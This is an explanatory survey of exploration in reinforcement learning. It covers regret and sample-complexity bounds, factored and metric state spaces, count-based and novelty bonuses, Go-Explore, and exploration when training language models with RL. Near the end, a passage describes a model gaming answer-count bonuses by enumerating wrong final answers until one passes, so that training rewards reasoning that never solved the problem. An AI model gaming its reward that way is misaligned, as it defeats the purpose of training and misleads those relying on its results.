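| Delayed Q-learning (2006) | Steps spent acting badly | N · k · T⁴/ε⁴ | 6.7 × 10^10 |
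| Mormax (2010) | Steps spent acting badly | N · k · T⁴/ε² | 6.7 × 10^8 |
| UCRL2 (2008) | Regret | D · N · √(k · t) | 3.5 × 10^7 if D = 20 |
| Q-learning with bonuses (2018) | Regret | √(T⁴ · N · k · M) | 3.4 × 10^7 |
| UCBVI (2017) and its successors | Regret | √(T³ · N · k · M) | 1.7 × 10^6 |

The settings differ, so the last column is only a rough guide. An agent that learns in episodes benefits from regular restarts, but the bounds in the last two rows also allow the transition probabilities to change from one step of the episode to the next.

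### Where the savings came from

Part of the reduction needed only a standard inequality. Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof requires every estimated transition probability to be within ε/(2NT) of the truth. The error of an average normally shrinks as 1/√K1, but they use a weaker form of the inequality in which it shrinks as 1/K1^(1/3), and this is why their formula contains a cube. With the usual form, and δ = 0.05, the threshold in the example is

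K1 = 2 · (2NT/ε)² · ln(6Nk²/δ) ≈ 1.3 × 10^9

which is about 3,600 times lower. Strehl and colleagues save more by limiting the total error over all next states instead of the error of each probability. Their threshold grows as N · T²/ε², which is 840,000 in the example before constants and logarithms. It still contains a factor of N because the agent estimates up to N probabilities for each action, and with N · k actions to learn, the full bound grows as N².

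Delayed Q-learning does not estimate the transition probabilities. Its Q table starts with optimistic values. Once the agent has collected m new results for an action, it averages r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) over them and adds a small constant ε1. It replaces the table entry with the result only if this lowers the entry by at least ε1. No entry can fall below zero, so with rewards of at most 1 each entry changes at most 1/(ε1(1 − γ)) times. The Q-learner with a cost per step has a polynomial bound for a similar reason. Because delayed Q-learning averages a single number instead of estimating N probabilities, m grows only logarithmically with N, and its bound is proportional to N. But this bound has higher powers of T and 1/ε than the R-max bound, so it is lower only when N is above T/ε, which is 200 in the example.

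Oddly, an agent with a model then seemed to need more exploration than one without. Szita and Szepesvári showed with their algorithm Mormax that using a model does not require this extra exploration. Mormax plans as R-max does but keeps collecting new batches of samples, and it re-estimates an action only when its value has dropped noticeably. Each new batch is independent of the values the agent computed before collecting it, so the batch only has to be large enough to estimate the average of those values over the possible next states. This takes far fewer samples than estimating every transition probability accurately.

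The resulting bound is proportional to N up to logarithmic factors, but its constants are large. With δ = 0.05, Szita and Szepesvári's formula requires about 1.3 × 10^9 samples per batch in the example, partly because it contains a factor of 1,800. They call such bounds "extremely conservative" and doubt that discarding old samples makes sense in practice.

### Why a shrinking bonus beats a fixed threshold

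The average of n noisy results typically misses the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so a bonus of β/√n is about as large as the error that could still be making a good action look bad. If the bonus shrank much faster, the agent might abandon the best action after a few unlucky results. If it shrank more slowly, the agent would keep testing actions it already had good reason to reject.

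Suppose a single state has four actions worth 0.9, 0.88, 0.8 and 0.4, β is 1, and the averages equal the true values. The agent stops trying an inferior action by the time its value plus 1/√n falls below 0.9. With a fixed threshold, the gaps between actions aren't known in advance, so the threshold has to suit the smallest difference that matters. If that difference is 0.01, the agent has to try every action 10,000 times.

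| Value of the action | Tries with the bonus, at most | Tries with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 10,000 |
| Total reward lost | 62 | 6,200 |

The bonus saves most on the worst actions, which are also the most costly to keep trying.

The same rule explains the square root in the regret bounds. An optimistic agent's loss on a step is, roughly, no more than the bonus for the action it took. Over n tries of one action the bonuses add up to

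β · (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + ... + 1/√n) ≤ 2β√n

The total bonus over all actions is largest when the agent spreads its t steps evenly over the N · k actions, and is then at most 2β√(N · k · t). UCBVI improves on this by making the bonus depend on how much the value of the next state actually varies. These variances add up to at most about T² over an episode, whereas a bonus based on the largest possible variation uses T² at every step.

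MBIE's bound is no better than R-max's in the worst case, because all the inferior actions may be only about ε worse than the best one. Strehl and Littman proved an advantage for MBIE only on some problems, such as those with a single state and clear differences between the actions.

### Measured comparisons

Strehl and Littman compared MBIE, MBIE-EB, R-max and E3 on two small simulated tasks over 5,000 steps. They tried a range of settings for each algorithm and reported the best.

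RiverSwim has six states in a row. Swimming left always works, and the reward at the left end is 5. Swimming right usually leaves the agent in place and sometimes moves it forward, but the reward at the right end is 10,000. All four algorithms found the large reward. The best threshold for R-max and E3 was 16 tries, whereas Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula gives about 10^11 for six states, T = 20 and ε = 0.1. For 5,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the formula for MBIE-EB's bonus gives a β of about 54 times the maximum reward, but 0.4 worked best.

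SixArms is a slot machine with six arms, each of which sometimes sends the agent to a room where it can collect rewards. The arms most likely to work lead to the smallest rewards. The two versions of MBIE soon ruled out the poor arms and behaved almost optimally. R-max and E3 did worse at every setting. With a low threshold they settled on an inferior arm too early, and with a high one they wasted many tries on arms that were clearly poor. The four-action example showed the same weakness of a fixed threshold.

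The experiment supports the argument for bonuses, but it used only two tasks, both chosen to make exploration matter. In earlier work on the same tasks, Strehl and Littman found that a simple model-based agent with ε-greedy exploration failed to learn quickly on either.

### Why N · k remains

Without further assumptions, no method can safely skip an action just because it has tried similar ones. Suppose an agent never tries one of the actions in a state it can easily reach. It can't tell apart two environments that differ only in what that action does, so it behaves the same way in both. If the action is useless in one and gives by far the highest reward in the other, the agent must fail in the second.

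When rewards are noisy, trying an action once is not enough to judge it. To show this, Strehl and colleagues build an environment from N copies of a bandit problem. In each copy, one safe action always gives a reward of 0.5 + ε. Every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, except that one of them may give 1 with probability 0.5 + 2ε. After each choice, the agent moves to a randomly chosen copy.

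Telling the better coin from a fair one takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, or 400 if the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. Each state has k − 1 such coins, and what the agent learns in one state is of no use in another. It must also avoid being misled in any of the N states, which adds a logarithm. The number of steps spent acting badly therefore grows at least as

(N · k/ε²) · ln(N/δ)

The proof makes two simplifying assumptions about how the algorithm chooses and changes its policy, but Strehl and colleagues expect the result to hold without them. For learning in episodes, Domingues and colleagues (2021) proved that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least on the order of √(T³ · N · k · M) once M is large enough. UCBVI's leading term can therefore be improved only by constant and logarithmic factors.

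Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that a learner would still need at least this order of samples even with a simulator that let it try any action in any state at any time. In the worst case, therefore, having to travel to the states it needs to learn about adds almost nothing to the number of samples a learner needs with the best directed methods. The remaining samples are needed to measure noisy outcomes.

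### Burn-in and logarithms

UCBVI's full bound has a second term, N² · k · T³, which doesn't grow with the number of episodes. It outweighs the leading term until M reaches about N³ · k · T³, or 150 million episodes in the example. Researchers call this the burn-in cost. Zhang and colleagues removed it by analysing a modified version of the MVP algorithm, whose bound has the optimal form from the first episode.

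The bound still contains logarithms raised to the fifth power. Without them, it gives 84,000 episodes for the example, or 1.7 million steps. For that many episodes and δ = 0.05, the logarithms multiply this by about four million. The complete guarantee is therefore still above the random walk's two million steps, even though the leading term without logarithms is now below it.

*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removed the logarithms from the leading term. In earlier versions of UCBVI, every bonus contains a fixed logarithm of M so that the agent almost never underestimates an action. In the new version, this logarithm shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. The agent then sometimes underestimates an action, and much of the proof shows that the total loss from these errors is small. But the new bound brings back a burn-in term, N² · k · T³ · (log M)². Ignoring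 constants, this is the larger term in the example until about 1.7 × 10^14 episodes.

Li and Tsuchiya (2026) closed the same kind of gap in a harder setting, where an adversary chooses the losses and the agent sees only the losses for the actions it takes. Their regret bound, in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

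Other recent bounds are lower for environments easier than the worst case. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) studies regret when the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin. After enough episodes, regret in these environments grows much more slowly than √M.

Deterministic environments are easier still. For these, *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives a regret of about N · k times the span, which, apart from logarithms, doesn't grow with time. The agent has to know the span in advance. On the 20-move lock, the best policy collects about one reward more from its best starting state than from its worst, so the span is about 1 and the regret is about 42, ignoring constants and logarithms. Opening the lock and returning to the start takes 21 steps, so losing 42 rewards is equivalent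 to losing 882 steps, which equals the limit that Kakade's argument gives for E3 on the same lock with T = 21.

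## State spaces too large to visit state by state

A bound that is polynomial in the number of states is little help when that number is exponential in the size of the problem. A panel of 30 on-off switches has 2^30 settings, or about 1.07 billion. If each action flips one switch and only one setting gives a reward, a directed agent with a perfect record of the settings it has visited can work through them without repeating any, but it still needs about 540 million steps on average. Flipping switches at random takes about 1.1 billion. Both averages are polynomial in the number of states, and keeping the record only halves the number of steps.

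When the states are texts, there are too many to visit one by one. A vocabulary of k tokens (words or pieces of words) gives k^H possible texts of H tokens, which is about 10^94 when k = 50,000 and H = 20.

Better algorithms can't fix this in general, because even the best ones need on the order of N · k samples in the worst case. *Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003) points out that any method whose sample requirement grows more slowly with N has to assume something about the environment.

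### Models made of small parts

One such assumption is that the state consists of many variables, each of which depends on only a few others. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) gives the example of a robot whose next location depends on its position, speed and orientation, but not on what it is carrying or how much paper is in the printer. The agent can then keep a small table for each variable instead of one enormous table of transitions. Each row of a variable's table lists the probabilities of its next value for one action and one setting of the variables that influence it.

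Suppose a state consists of 30 yes/no variables, there are four actions, and each variable's next value depends on three variables. Each variable then has 2³ = 8 rows per action, so the whole model has 30 · 8 · 4 = 960 rows, whereas a tabular agent would have 4.3 billion state-action pairs to learn. Each step gives the factored agent one observation for each of the 30 variables. If 100 observations per row are enough and the agent spreads them evenly, it can learn the whole model in 960 · 100 / 30 = 3,200 steps. It can then predict what each action will do in about a billion states, nearly all of which it has never visited.

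Kearns and Koller's algorithm extends E3 to this setting. It classifies table rows, rather than states, as known or unknown, and the pigeonhole argument applies to rows. E3's extra state s0, which stands for everything unknown, was difficult to carry over because adding it directly would destroy the factored structure. Kearns and Koller instead give every variable one additional value, "wandering". In the agent's model, a variable takes this value as soon as the agent uses an unknown row, and keeps it from then on. Once any variable is wandering, the exploitation plan gets no positive reward and the exploration plan gets a reward. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of table entries and the horizon T.

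The theorem also requires the reward to be a sum of parts that each depend on only a few variables. The 30 switches have a very simple transition model, which an agent could learn in about 30 flips. But a reward for one exact setting depends on all 30 switches and cannot be written as a sum of rewards that each depend on fewer, so the theorem does not cover this example.

The algorithm must be given a list of which variables influence which, although later researchers found ways to learn that list. It also needs an external planner, and *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) notes that finding the best policy can take exponential time even when the model has a short description. So the theorem shows that few steps in the environment are enough, but the computation between steps may still be infeasible. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with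 Linear Value Functions* removes the need for an assumed planner, but only if the value function is a weighted sum of suitable local features.

For long-run average reward, the cost of learning also depends on the mixing time. Kearns and Koller note that in the Ising model, a standard model from physics, the mixing time can be exponential in the number of variables even though at most four neighbours influence each one. They prove a bound on the mixing time that is exponential only in the size of the largest group of variables that all influence one another, directly or indirectly. In two networks built for real applications, with ten and eight state variables, the largest group had three or four.

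### Distances between states

A robot in a building has infinitely many possible positions, but what it learns at one position usually holds a few centimetres away. Kakade, Kearns and Langford's algorithm, metric-E3, relies on this. The designer supplies a distance between state-action pairs, and a pair counts as known once the agent has m experiences within distance α of it. This assumes that m nearby experiences are enough to predict the action's effect with a total error of at most α.

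The covering number N(α) then replaces N. It is roughly the number of neighbourhoods of radius α needed to cover the space, and exactly the size of the largest cover from which no member can be removed. In one of their examples, an agent with a camera moves through a maze and can predict its movements anywhere it can see. Two places are at distance zero if they have a clear line of sight to each other, and infinitely far apart otherwise. The covering number is then the largest number of points one can place in the maze so that none is visible from another.

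The number of steps before the agent stops with a near-optimal policy is at most

T · m · N(α) · ln(1/δ) / (ε − α(T + 1)) + m · N(α)

where ε is the target accuracy and δ the allowed chance of failure. For a maze with room for 12 such points, with T = 20, m = 1, ε = 0.1, α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 9,100 steps. E3 itself would have no finite bound here. Part of the improvement comes from a new version of the Simulation Lemma, in which the error in a policy's average reward is at most α(T + 1), however many states there are.

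Dividing the maze into cells and running E3 on those can fail, as Kakade and colleagues explain. Where three cells meet, a tiny difference in the agent's position decides which cell it enters next, so the current cell alone doesn't determine the probabilities of the next one. Metric-E3 keeps all states separate and uses experience from nearby ones. Like the factored algorithm, it assumes a planner is available. A known sampling method can plan with an amount of computation that doesn't depend on N but grows exponentially with T.

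Covering numbers are small only in spaces with few dimensions. If each neighbourhood is a tenth as wide as the space in each direction, covering the space takes about 100 neighbourhoods in two dimensions, a million in six, and 10^30 in thirty.

### Disagreement between models

In *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, Mikael Henaff replaces counts and distances with a set of candidate models, one of which has to be correct. The agent looks for a policy about which two of the remaining models make very different predictions. They can't both be right, so following the policy produces data that contradict at least one, which the agent discards. When no policy produces much disagreement among the remaining models, the agent picks any one of them and exploits it.

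To measure how hard an environment is, Henaff arranges the models' errors in a matrix. Each row is a policy, each column a model, and each entry is how wrong that model is in the states that policy visits. If the matrix has rank d, all its columns are mixtures of d basic patterns of error, and the agent doesn't have to discover each model's faults separately. Leaving out logarithms, the number of episodes is at most on the order of

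T^5 · d² · k^4 / ε²

The bound depends on the number of candidate models only through its logarithm, so going from a million models to a billion multiplies the bound by about 1.5. The rank is at most N, and in a factored MDP it is at most the number of parameters.

The bound doesn't depend on N, but it can still be very large. For the 30 variables above, d can be as high as 960. With that d, T = 20, k = 4 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 7.5 × 10^16 episodes, or about 17 million for each of the 4.3 billion state-action pairs. The theorem becomes useful only when N is much larger than it is here.

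The exact algorithm would also have to check every candidate model, which is rarely feasible, so Henaff tested an approximation with four to eight neural networks. One task was a combination lock with three states per level, one of them a dead end, and random bits added to every observation. On long locks, PPO never found the reward. A DQN did well when the only rewards were the large ones, though it often needed more samples than Henaff's agent. But when small rewards led towards the dead ends, only Henaff's agent learned the best policy on the longer locks. On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, Henaff's agent needed fewer than 300 episodes, while the DQN needed about 1,200.

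A handful of networks can all make the same wrong predictions about a region none of them was trained on. Their predictions would then agree, so the agent would never go there. Henaff reports that different starting weights and training batches made the networks vary enough in practice.

### When good features are not enough

Most large applications rely on a looser kind of structure. A neural network turns each state into a list of d numbers, called features, and a weighted sum of these is meant to predict the value of each action. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that even when the sum predicts these values closely, learning with d features instead of N states can still require an exponential number of samples.

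The environment in the proof is a binary tree with H levels. The agent starts at the root, goes left or right at each level, and gets a reward of 1 at a single leaf. Without features, it has to try leaves until it finds the right one. The proof shows that even accurate features can fail to help the agent find that leaf. It assigns each state a random direction in d dimensions as its features. When d is large, a huge number of random directions are almost at right angles to one another. If the weights are the features of the rewarded leaf, the weighted sum is about 1 at that leaf and within a small error, δ, of zero at the others. So good weights exist, but each leaf has its own set, and the agent learns almost nothing from trying one leaf about which of the other sets is correct.

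The number of episodes needed is at least on the order of the smallest of N, 2^H and exp(d · δ²/16). With d = 32,000 features, an error of δ = 0.1 and a tree of H = 30 levels, this lower bound is about 5 × 10^8 episodes.

The difficulty remains even if the agent already knows the whole tree. Du and colleagues conclude that it isn't exploration "in the standard sense", since only the reward is unknown. The agent can use directed exploration to reach any leaf, but it doesn't know which leaf has the reward.

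The result depends on the small error. Earlier work showed that in a deterministic environment where the features predict the best values *exactly*, an agent makes at most d mistakes, one for each independent direction it has yet to test. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) settled an open question by showing that exact features are not enough in general. With random rewards at the last step, any reliable planner needs a number of samples exponential in either d or the horizon, even with a simulator that lets it try any action in any state. In the paper's construction, the best action's advantage is exponentially small near the end of an episode, where noise makes it hard to detect.

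Stronger assumptions restore polynomial bounds. According to Weisz and colleagues, a learner with a simulator needs only polynomially many samples if the features can express the value of every policy, not just the best one. This condition is hard to check for a neural network, so the evidence for directed exploration in deep learning is mainly experimental.

### Counting what never repeats

For several years, the main test for those experiments was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. An agent that sees only the screen can't use a table of counts, because few images repeat exactly. Nearly every count would be 0 or 1, so the bonus would be about the same everywhere.

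Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, obtained counts from a density model, a program that learns how probable each image is. The idea is to see how much the model's estimate changes after it trains on an image once more. Let ρ be the image's probability before this and ρ′ its probability afterwards. If the model behaved like a table with n visits to the image among m visits in total, then

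ρ = n/m and ρ′ = (n + 1)/(m + 1)

Solving for n gives the pseudo-count:

n = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one image's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.010989, its pseudo-count is 10. If another's nearly doubles, from 0.001 to 0.001998, its pseudo-count is 1. A bonus of 1/√n is about three times as large for the second image as for the first. An image the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if it closely resembles familiar ones, whereas a table would give it a count of zero.

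The formula breaks down if training on an image doesn't make it more probable, because the pseudo-count is then negative or infinite. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists this increase in probability among the conditions on the density model and adds that the model's learning rate has to fall over time. These conditions are awkward to meet with neural networks. Amin and colleagues describe another variant that applies the density model to the agent's features instead of the pixels.

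In the comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues, ε-greedy did badly on Montezuma's Revenge, while agents with any of the bonuses reliably reached 2,500 points. The original pseudo-counts did as well as the newer bonuses, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. All the methods scored higher than in the papers that introduced them, mostly because the underlying agent was stronger.

### The error of a random network

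A density model is hard to build for images. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a simpler way to track what the agent has seen, with two neural networks that start with random weights. The first never changes and turns each image into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second learns to produce the same numbers by training on the images the agent encounters. The bonus is the second network's squared error, which is low on familiar images because the network has trained on similar ones, and usually high on unfamiliar images.

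Unlike older prediction-error bonuses, this one doesn't attract the agent to states just because what follows them is random, since the target depends only on the current image. An endless supply of new images would still distract the agent.

Burda and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, their agent was the first to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It occasionally finished the first level. The agent also combined the bonus with the game's own rewards in a new way, so the result isn't due to the bonus alone. *HAC Explore* (2021) says the method had not been shown to work over long distances in tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints.

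The error also measures past visits less precisely than a count does. Two equally new images can start with different errors because the random numbers for one are harder to learn, and their errors may shrink at different rates. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses this inconsistency by drawing the target from a normal distribution instead of fixing it. This allows a mathematical analysis of how the bonus declines, but the analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states, according to the paper.

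### Returning before exploring

An agent that explores using a bonus has to return to the edge of the region it has explored before it can go further, and it may stop trying to return or fail on the way. *Go-Explore* (2019) separates returning from exploring. The agent keeps an archive of "cells", which are groups of similar game states, together with a route to each. It picks a cell, returns there without random moves, and only then acts at random. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with any better routes to old ones. In a second phase, the agent learns a robust policy from the best routes it has found.

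The combination lock shows how much returning to stored states matters. Suppose the agent stores each state it reaches, picks one of them uniformly at random, walks there from the start and makes one random move. With i + 1 states stored, it picks the furthest with probability 1/(i + 1) and then moves forward with probability 1/2. A lock of 20 moves then takes 3,080 steps on average, compared with 2,097,150 for a random walk. The agent's exploratory moves are as random as those of the random walk, but it uses the stored states to choose where they start.

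The follow-up *First return, then explore* (2020) reports scores on Montezuma's Revenge well above the human world record of 1.2 million. The game's score overflows at one million, which the standard software counted as a loss of a million points. No earlier agent had scored high enough to expose this bug, and the researchers had to fix it before the agent could learn to go further. One version of the agent, which used a learned policy to return, also learned to lose a life to get back quickly to the entrance of a room. It kept arriving at the treasure room with no lives left, and another bug then prevented it from reaching the next level, so the researchers ended its games at the first death.

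Go-Explore's scores depend on someone deciding which game states belong in the same cell. With this decision, the designer in effect supplies the small state space that the tabular theorems need. If the cells are too fine, the archive fills up with trivial variations, and if they are too coarse, the agent throws away progress. The scores therefore don't mean that Go-Explore is hundreds of times better at exploring in general.

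### Newer ways to choose where to go

Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the idea of going somewhere first, but their agent chooses its destination by a rule from classical search. Their method, SIERL, gives a state that the agent has visited n times a familiarity of n/(n + 1), and multiplies the familiarities along the route to a possible sub-goal. A route of ten states with nine visits each scores 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A distant sub-goal therefore counts as unfamiliar until the agent has practised the whole route. The agent drops sub-goals that are too familiar. Among the rest, it favours those with a low estimated cost of reaching the sub-goal and then the final goal. Unlike R-max, it also prefers less novel sub-goals, on the grounds that it should master what it is already practising before it goes further.

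Over ten runs on small grid worlds, SIERL matched novelty bonuses in three hallways that required an exact series of moves. In a world of four rooms, it did worse than the bonuses at reaching the main goal but better than every other method at reaching randomly chosen places. The reward was −1 for each step and 0 for reaching the goal, as in Koenig and Simmons's analysis, so the simpler agents may have had some optimism built in. SIERL also needs visit counts and so far works only with discrete states. Sotirchos and colleagues suggest extending it with pseudo-counts.

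An agent can also explore well without being designed to. In single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, the agent gets one goal state and no rewards. It learns vectors for states and actions, so that an action's vector points in a similar direction to the vectors of the states that tend to follow it. It then chooses actions whose vectors point in a similar direction to the goal's vector. Earlier work found that such agents learn difficult robot-arm tasks without exploration bonuses, visit counts or sub-goals.

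Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explain why. At the start, all the vectors are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. Through training, the agent learns to tell states apart. The component that all the vectors share doesn't help with this, so it fades from the vectors of states the agent visits. Those states stop resembling the goal, and the agent heads for states that still resemble it. Once the agent reaches the goal, training instead makes the states along the successful path more similar to the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues compare this to R-max, where every untried action also looks ideal until the agent learns otherwise. As with optimistic starting values, the agent's estimates themselves serve as the record of what it has tried.

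Bastankhah and colleagues tested whether similarity drives the agent's behaviour by changing the vectors. When they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal, the agent kept visiting the patch, and often made a detour there even after it had learned to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided it. Both results are good evidence for the explanation. When they replaced the vectors with a table that stored each pair's similarity separately, the agent needed about 100 times more samples. A version with vectors but no neural network explored well, so the advantage seems to come from describing many states with few numbers. They give no bound on the number of samples, and in the worst case the agent might still have to search every state.

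### Language models and the value of a good first guess

Reinforcement learning of language models appears to contradict most of this. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the reward often comes only at the end, when a program checks the answer. The states form a tree like Du and colleagues', except that each state has tens of thousands of branches. In the basic method, the model samples several answers to each problem token by token, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. This sampling is Boltzmann exploration, and it is undirected because the model keeps no record of which answers it has tried.

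It works because the model has already learned from a great deal of human text and doesn't start from uniform choice. If it gives a correct answer with probability p, the expected number of samples until the first correct one is 1/p, however many texts are possible. Suppose, as a simplification, that each token keeps the answer on course with the same probability and that one wrong token ruins it:

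| Chance that a token is right | Samples for 20 tokens | Samples for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (uniform choice) | about 10^94 | about 10^940 |
| 50% | 1.05 million | 1.6 × 10^60 |
| 80% | 87 | 2.4 × 10^19 |
| 90% | 8 | 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 1.2 | 7.5 |

Every row of the table is still exponential in length. Pretraining changes the base of the exponential, and when the base is close enough to 1, the growth doesn't matter at practical lengths. The task is easier for real models than the table suggests, because many wordings of an answer are correct and a model can fix its mistakes, and both count towards p.

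This agrees with another result in the paper by Du and colleagues. Under the same kind of assumption about features, a learner that can watch an expert needs only polynomially many samples, while one that must find good behaviour by trial and error needs exponentially many. Pretraining on human text is largely learning by watching experts.

### Answers the model rarely gives

Suppose training samples 16 answers to each problem in each of ten passes, or 160 answers per problem. If the chance p that an answer is correct stays at 1 in 100, the chance of seeing at least one correct answer is 80%. At 1 in 1,000 it is 15%, and at 1 in a million it is 0.016%. Taken alone, a problem that the model almost never solves will stay unsolved, because training has no correct answer to reinforce. Using the exact gradient instead of samples wouldn't help. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of a correct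 answer is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is tiny, as on the chain where policy gradients vanish.

But training a model on one problem can also improve it on others. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, so its probability p of solving the problem is 10^−10. If the same steps occur in easier problems, training on those might raise each to 50%. The harder problem's p would then be about 1 in 1,000, a ten-million-fold increase, before the model had ever solved it. Training can therefore lead to answers that were practically out of reach at the start, but only if a series of easier problems leads up to them. Training on the easier problems resembles starting some episodes of the combination lock close to the reward.

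Two similar training runs can therefore give opposite impressions of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. A run on problems of a single difficulty will mostly make the model more reliable at producing answers it could already give, while a long enough run on problems that get harder in well-chosen steps can teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

The number of attempts allowed in the test also matters. Suppose training raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.30 to 0.95 on one problem and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.001 on another. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 48%. With 200 attempts, it falls from 99% to 59%, because the original model would almost certainly have solved the second problem. Both tests are valid, since one attempt measures what a user gets and 200 attempts measure how much is left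 for further training to find.

### Why the answers become less varied

Training can reduce variety even among answers that are equally good. Suppose a model gives one correct solution with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. The average reward is 0.4. The gradient for each kind of answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, so the gradient is 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18 for the common solution and 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.06 for the rare one. After one large step (five times the gradient), their probabilities are about 0.70 and 0.13. Both have increased, but the common solution has gone from three times as likely as the rare one to more than five times as likely.

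With a limited number of samples, chance adds to the effect, since a rare solution that isn't sampled gets no reinforcement. The model then explores by drawing its next batch of answers from the narrower distribution. If the rare approach is the only one that works on harder problems, the model may almost never produce it by the time it is needed.

An entropy bonus slows the model's narrowing onto one approach, but it adds probability to hopeless tokens as readily as to promising ones. Scoring the model by the best of several answers, as in Nishimori and colleagues' objective, is more selective. Once one approach almost always succeeds, making it slightly more likely barely improves the best of eight attempts, so training puts less pressure on the model to give up the alternatives.

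### Keeping a record of answers

Exploration bonuses based on counts face the same problem in language models as in Atari games. Long texts almost never repeat, so counting them is useless, and the designer has to count something coarser. In mathematics, the final answer is an obvious candidate. If a model has answered 17 in 60 attempts, 42 in 39 attempts and 5 in one, a bonus of 1/√n for an answer seen n times gives 0.13, 0.16 and 1.00. If the checker has already rejected 17, another attempt that ends in 17 is wasted. The bonus discourages such repeats, whereas ordinary sampling doesn't take earlier attempts into account.

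A model can keep collecting bonuses for new final answers by giving wrong ones. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, the model could try each number in turn and eventually give the right one without having solved the problem. Training would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Counting solution methods instead of final answers would avoid this, but would require a way to judge when two solutions use the same method. A prediction-error bonus has a similar problem, because nonsense is also hard to predict.

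Returning to stored states looks more promising for text than it was for games. The state is just the text so far, so a program can save a partial solution and continue from it as often as needed, with no risk of failing on the way back. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. If it writes complete solutions, it needs about a million attempts on average to get one right. If a checker can verify each step right after the model writes it, the model can keep the correct steps and retry the others, and needs about 40 steps in total. This reduction depends entirely on the checker. If all partial solutions look equally good until the end, saving them shortens each attempt but doesn't reduce the number of endings the model has to try.
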